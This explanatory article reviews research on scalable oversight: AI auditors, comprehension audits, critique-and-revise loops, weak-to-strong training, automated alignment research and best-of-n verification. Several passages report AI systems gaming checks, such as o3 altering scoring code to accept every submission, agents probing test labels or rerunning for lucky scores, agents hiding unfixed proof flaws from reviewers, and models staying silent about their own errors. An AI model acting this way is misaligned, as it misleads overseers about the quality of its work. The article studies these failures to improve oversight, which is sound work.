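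In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 altered the scoring code and wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now accept every submission. Agents that write less about what they are doing may be harder to catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for jobs where nearly every case matters. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 80 of them along with 495 innocent transcripts, and miss 20. Only 14% of its flags would be correct. But someone who knows both error rates can still recover the true share from the 5.75% of transcripts flagged:

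(5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%.

This estimate is sensitive to errors in the assumed rates. If the false-alarm rate were really 5.5%, the same formula would give about 1.7%. Labeling a sample carefully enough to measure the auditor's error rates is therefore an important job for people, even when they can't read most of the transcripts. The sample also has to resemble the transcripts the auditor will read. Hall and Thompson's figures come mostly from agents working on METR's test tasks, so they may not apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

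### Comprehension audits

People can't label samples or question an AI auditor if they no longer understand the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this is already happening at AI laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher has said he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and her colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so this is only indirect evidence that understanding has declined.

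Their proposed audit resembles a thesis defence:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained.
2. The people responsible explain it without AI assistance. They need a thorough understanding of its design and how it behaves, and good familiarity with its results. Nobody has to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since the whole field lacks that understanding.
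3. The auditors grade the explanation. Different people can cover different parts, but someone has to understand each key part.
4. If the group fails, it stops developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authorisation to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

Auditing a sample can reveal a widespread problem with modest effort. If a team doesn't understand 10% of its work, auditors who examine 20 randomly chosen pieces have an 88% chance of finding at least one that the team doesn't understand. At 1%, the chance drops to 18%, so audits are poor protection against a rare but serious gap.

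In the online shop, an auditor might ask what happens under patch B when two requests for the same order arrive at once. A developer who tried to answer might discover the flaw that every reviewer had missed. But if the auditor didn't think of that question, a developer who explained everything else well could pass the audit with the flaw still in place.

### Do frontier laboratories already use scalable oversight?

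Bodkin and colleagues also claim that "there is no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. They cite two definitions of scalable oversight. One is about using limited human oversight to align a model's training, and the other, from Bowman and colleagues, is about supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. Their example of progress is the 2024 debate study by Kenton and colleagues. If the claim covers only debate and similar methods for supervising systems that outperform their overseers, several of the laboratories' own papers are consistent with it. Google DeepMind's debate training and OpenAI's prover-verifier games were experiments, and the CriticGPT paper reports tests of a critic but doesn't describe routine use.

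Bodkin and colleagues' claim is wrong if scalable oversight includes AI help with work that is too plentiful for people to check. Trębacz and colleagues describe an AI critic that reviews code, is in large-scale daily use, and is documented by OpenAI itself. It also checks code written by OpenAI's coding agent, which is evidence against a second statement by Bodkin and colleagues, that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

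DeepSeekMath-V2 is harder to classify because it is a specialised mathematics model, which may not count as a production system. Late in its training, AI verifiers replaced people in labelling proofs, which is closer to the training use in the first definition. Laboratories publish few details of how they train their main commercial models, so the lack of other documented cases is only weak evidence that they don't use these methods.

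## When do AI-proposed improvements make the work better?

A verdict leaves the work as it was, but a critique can also go back to the generator, which can use it to write a better version. This **critique-and-revise loop** works as follows:

1. The generator writes an output.
2. A critic, which may be the same model, describes the flaws it finds.
3. The generator reads the request, its first output and the critique, and writes a revised version.
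4. The critic reviews the new version, and the loop continues until the critic has no more objections or the rounds run out.

In the online shop, the generator could respond to the critic's objection to patch A by changing the patch so that it checks a list of all the codes used on the order. The revised patch would then be similar to patch B.

### The critique phase of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, was an early use of this loop in training. The researchers started with a chat model trained only to be helpful and sent it requests meant to draw out harmful answers. They then asked the model to criticise its answer using a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. After four rounds of this, they trained a model on the rewritten answers so that it would give less harmful answers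 straight away.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. Larger models did almost as well when they were asked for a less harmful version without a critique, so much of the improvement seems to have come from the second attempt at answering.

Inaccurate objections do less damage when the task is removing harmful content, because an overstated objection usually just makes the answer more cautious than necessary. In a proof or a program, acting on a false objection can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the shop example, the critic wrongly claimed that patch B crashes on an empty order. A generator that acted on this claim might add a check that skips the list of used codes in some cases, which would bring back the original bug.

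### When revision does more harm than good

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how often each of these things happens:

net gain = (share wrong × share repaired) − (share right × share broken).

Suppose a loop repairs 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. Its effect depends on how good the generator already is:

| Answers wrong at first | Repaired, as a share of all answers | Broken, as a share of all answers | Net gain, in points |
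|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.0% | 3.0% | +9.0 |
| 20% | 6.0% | 4.0% | +2.0 |
| 10% | 3.0% | 4.5% | −1.5 |
| 2% | 0.6% | 4.9% | −4.3 |

This loop stops being worthwhile once the generator is wrong less than about 14% of the time. The same critic can therefore help one model but harm its more accurate successor, even if the chance of breaking a right answer doesn't change.

Even strong models can break a large share of the correct work they are asked to fix. When Zhan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to fix correct programs, it broke 9.3% of them. Suppose 5% of a team's programs had bugs and the team asked the model to fix all its programs. At that rate, even if the model repaired every bug, the share of correct programs would fall from 95% to about 91%.

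Developers can limit how many right answers are broken by revision if they revise only what a checker rejects. The share of right answers broken then can't exceed the share that the checker wrongly rejects. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a proof checker built for this purpose. One agent proposes errors, and another decides whether each is real and serious, so false objections are less likely to reach the generator. In a test on competition problems, the researchers set the checkers to reject no more than 5% of correct solutions. OSVerify rejected 70.4% of wrong solutions, compared with 38.4% for a majority vote of 16 ordinary checks by the same model.

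### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

In 2023, language models often couldn't improve their own answers by revising them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 review and revise its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Over two rounds, 7.6% of all answers went from wrong to right and 8.8% went from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. The model corrected about 32% of its wrong answers and changed about 12% of its right answers to wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the known answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right.

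In 2024, Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its own answers, and its second attempts became better on average than its first. The training used problems with known answers, as did the critic training of Xi and colleagues.

More recent evidence suggests that models can often see a flaw in their work but don't look for it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified at once when asked directly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so would reduce their reward. Liu also cites research in which models that couldn't locate an error could often correct it once told where it was.

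A separate reviewer can help with this, even if it is a copy of the same model. In Rethlas, a proof-writing system that Liu describes, the generator has access to its earlier attempts, but the verifier sees only each new draft and its references. The reasoning that led the generator to accept the proof therefore doesn't influence the verifier. The process repeats until the verifier reports no critical errors and no gaps.

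Liu writes that self-checking reduces errors "only mildly". He helped build these systems, says his views are biased, and presents selected cases, so his account doesn't establish how often current models fix their own answers or make them worse.

### Learning from a weaker critic

If the generator is more capable than any available overseer, the critic has to be weaker than the generator. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak model can still be a useful critic because it doesn't have to solve the problem. It may be enough to identify a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking.

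They first tested this without any training. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.6%. It scored 72.1% after revising its answers in response to critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The gains on reasoning were smaller. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, and a different pair of models improved from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 competition mathematics problems, a gain of two problems. The researchers didn't test revision without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt itself, as with Constitutional AI.

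With 16 attempts at each science question, at least one was right 83.8% of the time without critiques and 90.4% with them. The gain disappeared when the researchers instead reused critiques that had turned a right answer wrong, wherever they could find them, and the figure dropped to 83.3%.

Jin and colleagues then used critiques to train the strong model, a method they call **on-policy critique distillation**:

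1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question, and the weak model criticises each answer.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the critique. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique also counts as relevant and useful under a set of written criteria.
3. For each critique they keep, the researchers compare what the strong model would write at each point of its first answer with and without the critique in view. They train it so that its predictions without the critique move towards its predictions with it.
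4. The updated model writes new answers, the weak model criticises them, and the process repeats.

For a question x, a first answer y and a critique f, the training reduces

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ).

Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, y₍<t₎ is the answer up to that point, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the model is writing patch A and is about to compare the new code with the previous one. Without a critique, it might give a 10% probability to checking a list instead. With the critique "consider other codes entered in between" in its context, it might give 70%. Training moves the 10% towards the 70%, so the model becomes more likely to write the better patch without a critique. The revised answers are used only to decide which critiques to keep.

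The table gives average accuracy over eight answers per question, all written without critiques:

| Task | Strong and weak model, in parameters | Before training | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 14 billion, 3.8 billion | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 4 billion, 1.7 billion | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

The gain on instructions lasted and was about two thirds of what critiques had added without training. Most of the gain on the science questions had disappeared by the end. The researchers found the best point using the same 121 questions they report the result on, so 42.7% is probably too favourable.

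Jin and colleagues present critiques as an alternative to training on the weak model's own answers or labels, which may be wrong when the task is too hard for it. They give no figures for a strong model trained on weak labels, so their results don't show whether critiques work better. The method also needs the right answers to decide which critiques to keep. The results show that a stronger model can learn from a weak model's critiques, but not that developers could pick out the good critiques on work nobody can check.

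### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that carries out, reviews and revises mathematical research. A mathematician agrees on goals with a coordinating agent, which sets up several parallel lines of work. In each, agents search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and draft a report. Several AI reviewers check the report's logic, references and computations, and the agents can mark it as finished only when every reviewer approves. If they can't satisfy the reviewers, the mathematician sees a warning that the report may contain unresolved problems.

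The research organisation Epoch AI tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19%. But the system had up to 48 hours per problem, no limit on how much text it could generate, and tools that the model alone didn't have, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reviewing and revising.

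A critique can be useful even when the agents can't act on it. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician, asked the system about an open problem in group theory, and a reviewer found a flaw in the proof it produced. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was very clever, and realised from the reviewer's objection that he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. Lackenby saw the idea only because the system hadn't discarded work that failed review.

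Zheng and colleagues also report that the loop sometimes fails. Agents and reviewers can get stuck in endless rounds of rejection and revision, in which the reasoning gets worse. Less often, agents that can't fix a flaw keep rewriting the argument until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw.

More rounds of review don't necessarily solve this last problem. Suppose each revision of a flawed proof has a 10% chance of fixing the flaw and a 5% chance of hiding it from the reviewers, who otherwise reject the proof. If the agents keep revising until the reviewers approve, a third of the approved proofs will still be flawed. If the agents can't fix the flaw but can still hide it, every approved proof will be flawed.

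Liu gives an example of an error surviving revision. An OpenAI model drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and OSVerify found a major error that an earlier AI review had missed. The model repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

### Automated research on weak supervision

AI agents can also revise research methods, using experimental results in place of a critic's feedback. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model represents people overseeing a system more capable than they are.

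The score was the **performance gap recovered**:

(trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents, each given a different vague starting direction, shared their findings and code and recovered 0.97 after five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, far longer than the two people, at a cost of about $18,000.

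They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them gamed the score:

- They trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
- They changed their prediction on a single test example, checked whether the score went up, and so learned the correct label.
- On mathematics problems, where the task was to judge whether a solution was correct, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model.
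- On programming problems, they ran the code against tests instead of learning from the weak model.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the scoring. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that even an honest agent will end up with methods that suit the test set if it keeps whatever scores best. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

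Results on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the researchers let the agents adjust its settings but not its design. Another leading method recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on programming worse.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which of the weak model's labels are probably wrong and corrects them before training. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but it scored 0.78 in the full report, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get enough information from the larger model for the correction to work. A single trial isn't enough to show whether the better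 methods would transfer.

### Automated research on alignment failures

A follow-up study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), dealt with some of these problems by making the score harder to game. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, in small open models. The agents never saw the test questions. Another model checked their code before each run and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

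For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Closing 40%, 50% and 60% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 49%, while closing 90%, 90% and 0% gives 0%, so a method couldn't succeed by exploiting just one benchmark.

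Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top-scoring method for each kind of misbehaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. Selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced misbehaviour in conversations with an AI auditor called Petri. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

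These gains may have weakened other abilities. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but the tests were small, so a drop generally had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Revision can similarly break right answers while repairing wrong ones, but here the damage is to tasks the agents weren't trying to improve.

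The agents also outscored proposals from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the human figure averages all the proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. It is stronger evidence that repeated testing helps than that the agents have better ideas.

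A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported for the different kinds of misbehaviour was flagged. The agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning, which made the cheating easier to catch.

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for using weaker models to help align stronger ones. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and the researchers did not test whether such gains last through extensive further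 training on other tasks.

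## How much quality does choosing among several candidates add?

**Best-of-n** uses extra computation to generate n candidates rather than to revise one output, and the selector returns the candidate with the highest score. The search that kept the best of 28 CriticGPT critiques was an example. Developers can use best-of-n with a generator they can't retrain, because it changes only which output they keep.

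The result is good only if at least one candidate is good and the selector picks it. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that one is good, but it may not help the selector pick it.

### Ways of scoring candidates

A program is usually the most reliable scorer, where one exists. A test suite, for example, counts the tests each candidate passes, though several candidates may tie, as all three patches did in the online shop. A reward model takes little compute and works on any kind of text, but it only predicts how people would rate the candidate. A model that reasons through the candidate before scoring it, such as the DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier, takes more compute.

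Majority vote returns the most common answer, so it needs no separate scorer. It suits questions with short answers that a program can compare. Two correct code patches rarely match word for word, and Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, notes that exact voting on code mostly falls back on a default choice.

With enough candidates, the vote almost always picks the answer the generator gives most often. Suppose the generator gives the right answer 30% of the time. The vote will almost always be right if no single wrong answer makes up more than 10% of the generator's answers, but it will almost always be wrong if one wrong answer makes up 40%. In that second case, adding candidates makes a wrong result even more likely.

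The method of choosing among candidates can matter a lot. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, used a puzzle in which a model must combine four given numbers to reach a target. Majority vote picked a right answer 75.3% of the time. Using a small model to score how well each candidate's reasoning fitted its answer raised this to 96.9%. A few lines of code could check such answers perfectly, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

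### Tournaments

Judge models often give different pieces of complex work the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents that each sped up a slow database query, but only one had properly checked that the new query returned the same results. A judge model scoring their work from 1 to 5 gave both the same score in 88 of 100 runs.

Kwok and colleagues avoid ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives 60% to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4, the candidate gets 4.6. With this method and a 20-point scale, the correct solution scored higher in 77 of the 100 runs and the wrong one in the other 23. The wrong solution had never scored higher on the coarse scale, but breaking that scale's ties by coin toss would have picked the correct solution only about 56 times, so the finer scores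 were still an improvement.

The judge sees two candidates at a time, so choosing among many of them requires a tournament. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 candidates. Kwok and colleagues use a cheaper schedule:

1. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each candidate appears once in first place and once in second, which offsets any preference the judge has for one position.
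2. The k candidates with the best average results become pivots.
3. Every other candidate meets each pivot, and the pivots meet each other. The selector returns the candidate with the highest average chance of winning.

For n candidates and k pivots, this takes n + k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 74 with 20 candidates and three pivots. The saving matters only for large pools, since five candidates form just ten pairs.

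### The chance that any candidate is right

Suppose each candidate has an independent chance p of being right. All n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is right, called **coverage**, is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.2 of being right, ten candidates give 89% coverage, meaning an 89% chance that at least one is right. A selector's accuracy can't exceed coverage, because it can return a right candidate only if the pool contains one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that this limit holds even when the candidates aren't independent. A better verifier can bring a selector's accuracy closer to the limit, but raising the limit requires new candidates.

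The formula applies to one task at a time, and using the average p for a whole set of tasks overestimates coverage. If a generator solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is 20%, but its coverage can't exceed 50% however many candidates it produces. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a large effect of this kind in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It solved 128 competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

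Drawing some candidates from a second generator helps when the second does better on the tasks that the first keeps failing. However, different models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing candidates from the Llama model and Gemma-7B, another small model, was predicted to add 5 points if their failures were independent, but it added 1.6.

### The verifier ceiling

Now suppose a verifier accepts a share t of the correct candidates and a share f of the wrong ones. The selector picks at random among the accepted candidates and returns nothing if there are none.

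A candidate is both right and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). An accepted candidate is therefore right with probability

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Drawing more candidates doesn't change this probability. It only makes it less likely that the verifier accepts nothing. If s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts any one candidate, the chance of returning a right answer is

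tp/s × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, so tp/s is a ceiling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already studied how an imperfect verifier limits repeated sampling. Dorner, Chen and colleagues derived the expression for the ceiling in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025), and Iyengar gives the full formula.

The table shows the chance of returning a right answer with a verifier that has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1:

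| Chance p that a candidate is right | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | Ceiling | Coverage with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 18% | 66% | 69% | 69% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 63% |

On the hardest task, a hundred candidates will probably include a right one, but the verifier will also have accepted about ten wrong ones.

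When the verifier accepts a candidate, the odds that the candidate is right are multiplied by t/f, which is 9 here. At p = 0.2 the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, but at p = 0.01 they rise from 1:99 to only 9:99. Hard tasks therefore need far better verifiers. To reach a 90% ceiling at p = 0.01 with the same t, the verifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a hundredth of its current rate. Raising t to 1, so that the verifier accepts every right candidate, would lift the ceiling only from 8.3% to 9.2%.

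Sampling more candidates also makes the selector return wrong answers more often. At p = 0.2 with one candidate, it returns a right answer 18% of the time, a wrong one 8% of the time and nothing 74% of the time. With ten candidates, these figures become 66%, 29% and 5%. Ten candidates are better if only the number of right answers matters, but one might be better if a wrong answer could do serious harm.

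A verifier can reduce the success rate when returning nothing counts as a failure. Iyengar found this for an AI agent fixing bugs in real software. The agent fixed 32.5% of bugs with a single attempt at each. When a language model checked each fix and rejected those it thought more likely wrong than right, the rate fell to 25.1%, because some rejected fixes were correct.

A verifier's error rates also depend on the generator. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Stronger generators write fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of those programs pass a fixed set of tests. Developers therefore have to measure f again whenever they change the generator.

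### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n picks the highest scorer, which can turn out much better or much worse than picking at random among the accepted candidates. Suppose two verifiers give each candidate a high, medium or low score. If high and medium count as acceptance, both have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, but they differ in which candidates get high scores. The selector returns the highest scorer, breaks ties at random and always returns something. At p = 0.2, the results are:

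| | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right candidates that get a high score | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong candidates that get a high score | 1% | 5% |
| Success with 1 candidate | 20% | 20% |
| Success with 10 candidates | 73% | 53% |
| Success with 100 candidates | 88% | 20% |

Choosing at random among accepted candidates succeeds at most 69% of the time with either verifier. Picking the highest-scoring candidate exceeds 69% with verifier X, but with verifier Y, success rises at first as candidates are added and then falls back to where it started. A hundred candidates almost always include some with high scores, and verifier Y gives high scores to right and wrong candidates equally often, so its high-scoring candidates are no more likely to be right than any others.

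Dorner and colleagues prove the general version. As n grows, success depends on the ratio of t to f at the strictest threshold, where the verifier accepts only the very highest scores. If that ratio is α, success approaches

αp / (αp + 1 − p).

Here α is 30 for verifier X and 1 for verifier Y. Drawing candidates one at a time until one passes a strict threshold leads to the same limit and, under fairly weak assumptions, performs better for the same average computation.

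They also show that results with a few candidates generally can't predict results with many. Two verifiers can perform identically with a few candidates but differently with many, because the first gains depend on whether the verifier rejects clearly bad candidates, while later gains depend on its highest scores. A developer who tests best-of-10 and then deploys best-of-1,000 is therefore relying on verifier behaviour that the test barely covered.

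Iyengar found that the better rule for choosing a candidate depends on the task. On a set of mathematics problems, picking the candidate with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers gave 86 to 93% success, compared with about 81% for selection based on judges' verdicts. On difficult science questions, using the combined score gave about 43%, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge call per candidate.

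### Testing the formula

The ceiling formula assumes that p, t and f are known, but all three vary across real tasks. Iyengar, at Microsoft Research India, estimates this variation from a small set of tasks with known answers. The method, SPLIT, uses the estimate to predict success on other tasks and to divide a budget among more candidates, other generators and more checking. Iyengar tested it on published outputs from 26 models, many of them now old, with verifiers that included test suites, majority vote and judge models.

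Success leveled off well below coverage. On the mathematics problems, majority vote over the Llama model's answers stayed near 43%, while coverage reached 98%.

Iyengar compared SPLIT's forecasts with a trend line (a power law) fitted to the early results. With a simulated verifier, SPLIT's forecasts for up to 8,192 candidates were off by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for the trend line, which kept rising after success had levelled off. This test favoured SPLIT, because the simulated verifier behaved as its formula assumes. On programming problems with real tests, the errors were 2.1 points for SPLIT and 2.8 for the trend line. SPLIT was less accurate than the trend line when forecasting the results of picking the highest-scoring candidate, with an error of 3.3 points for the software agent, compared with 1.6. Those forecasts depend on the few highest scores, which a small sample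 measures poorly.

SPLIT was more useful for planning. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 points of the best way to spend the budget, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on the mathematics problems, mainly because a small budget didn't cover even one of its answers. Using nine judge calls per candidate instead of one added up to 4.8 points on the science questions but almost nothing on mathematics, where many wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges.

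These plans are reliable only if the labelled tasks resemble the ones developers will face, and known answers are hard to get for work that people can't check. The formula also treats candidates for the same task as independent, so near-duplicates could make its predictions too optimistic.

### How much of the achievable gain selectors capture

A perfect selector would always find a right candidate if there was one. The gap between its success and that of a single candidate is the most that selection can add. The table shows how much of this gap real selectors closed in two studies from July 2026:

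| Task and number of candidates | Selector | One candidate | With selector | Perfect selector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition programming, 5 | Tests published with the problem | 72.3% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 69% |
| Competition programming, 5 | Language model from the generator's family | 72.3% | 75.8% | 84.1% | 30% |
| Competition programming, 5 | Tests written by a model | 72.3% | 75.0% | 84.1% | 23% |
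| Competition programming, 5 | Smaller model from another family | 72.3% | 74.3% | 84.1% | 17% |
| Command-line tasks, 5 | Tournament | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Fixing software bugs, 3 | Tournament | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The programming results come from Hu, who generated the candidates with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The other two come from Kwok and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, as the judge. This judge improved GPT-5.5's results on the command-line tasks, although GPT-5.5 is a newer and stronger model. For the software bugs, the three candidates came from three different models, and using only the best of these models would have given 76.8%, only 1.4 points less than the tournament.

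Published tests did far better than the other selectors. But Hu regards them as close to an upper bound because they partly reveal the official answer. Hu also has not ruled out that they overlap with the tests used for grading. Most new work comes without published tests, and model-written tests were a weak substitute. For almost two thirds of the problems, either there were no model-written tests or no candidate passed them, so the selector usually had to return the first candidate.

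Hu calculates a selector's gain as the tasks it fixes minus those it spoils, much as with revision. A task is fixable if the first candidate is wrong but another is right. A language model from the generator's family fixed 58.7% of the 11.7% of tasks that were fixable, but it chose a wrong candidate on 4.7% of the 72.3% of tasks where the first candidate was right. The net gain was 6.9 − 3.4 = 3.5 percentage points. Selecting with model-written tests fixed far fewer tasks but spoiled almost none.

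A selector can lower accuracy when few tasks have both a wrong first candidate and a correct alternative. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu's generator gave the same answer all five times in 88% of cases. Even a perfect selector could have added only 3 percentage points to the first candidate's accuracy of 47.6%. Majority vote and one language-model selector lowered accuracy to 46.0%, and a second language-model selector lowered it to 45.3%. Hu recommends measuring the achievable gain on a small labelled sample before paying for any selector.

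When luck affects the outcome, a perfect selector's score can exaggerate what is achievable. Suppose a robot has ten plans, each of which works half the time. No selector could beat 50%, because the plans are equally good. But if researchers try each plan once, at least one will almost certainly work, so a perfect selector would score close to 100%. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) found this problem in tests of models that control robots. Trying each candidate once suggested that perfect selection would raise success from 46.1% to 58.3%, but repeated trials showed that much of the apparent gain came from choosing lucky runs. For one model, none of an apparent 3.1-point gain remained. The problem doesn't arise when a candidate's result is always the same, as with a patch that always passes or always fails its tests.

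### When a selector can check only some claims

For many tasks, no verifier can reliably judge a complete output, but a person or program can still check parts of it. Suppose patch C works only if the shop resets its variables for every order, and patch D works only if the variables persist. The developer could check which the shop does and get evidence for one patch and against the other, without reviewing either in full.

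Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, turn this idea into a selection method:

1. A program lists the claims made by the candidates and records whether each candidate asserts the claim, denies it or is silent. The candidates start with scores based on how common their answers are.
2. For each possible check, the program estimates how much the result would be expected to raise the best candidate's score, and divides this by the cost of the check.
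3. It runs the check with the highest value, updates every candidate that asserts or denies the claim, and repeats until the budget runs out or no check seems worth its cost.

A check is valuable only if it distinguishes between the leading candidates. If they all make the same claim, checking it can't change which one is chosen, however important the claim is.

Sharing checks in this way can, in principle, greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose 64 candidates represent every possible combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions. Six checks that are always right identify the correct candidate, whereas checking complete candidates one by one takes 60 checks to find it with 95% probability. Real candidates rarely differ so neatly, but when K candidates do, finding the correct one takes log₂K checks of claims, while the number of complete checks grows in proportion to K.

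Zhang and colleagues also prove that, when quality runs from 0 to 1, any checks that provide I nats of information about it can raise the expected quality of the chosen candidate by at most √(I/2). One nat is about 1.44 bits. A yes-or-no check that is right 54% of the time provides at most about 0.0032 nats, so it can raise expected quality by at most about 0.04. The real gain may be much smaller.

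The measured gains were small. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question. It beat majority vote by 0.26 to 0.58 points, and two of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. It significantly beat randomly chosen checks on only one set, where random checks did worse than majority vote. The researchers set the weight of each kind of check using the same questions they tested on, which may inflate the results.

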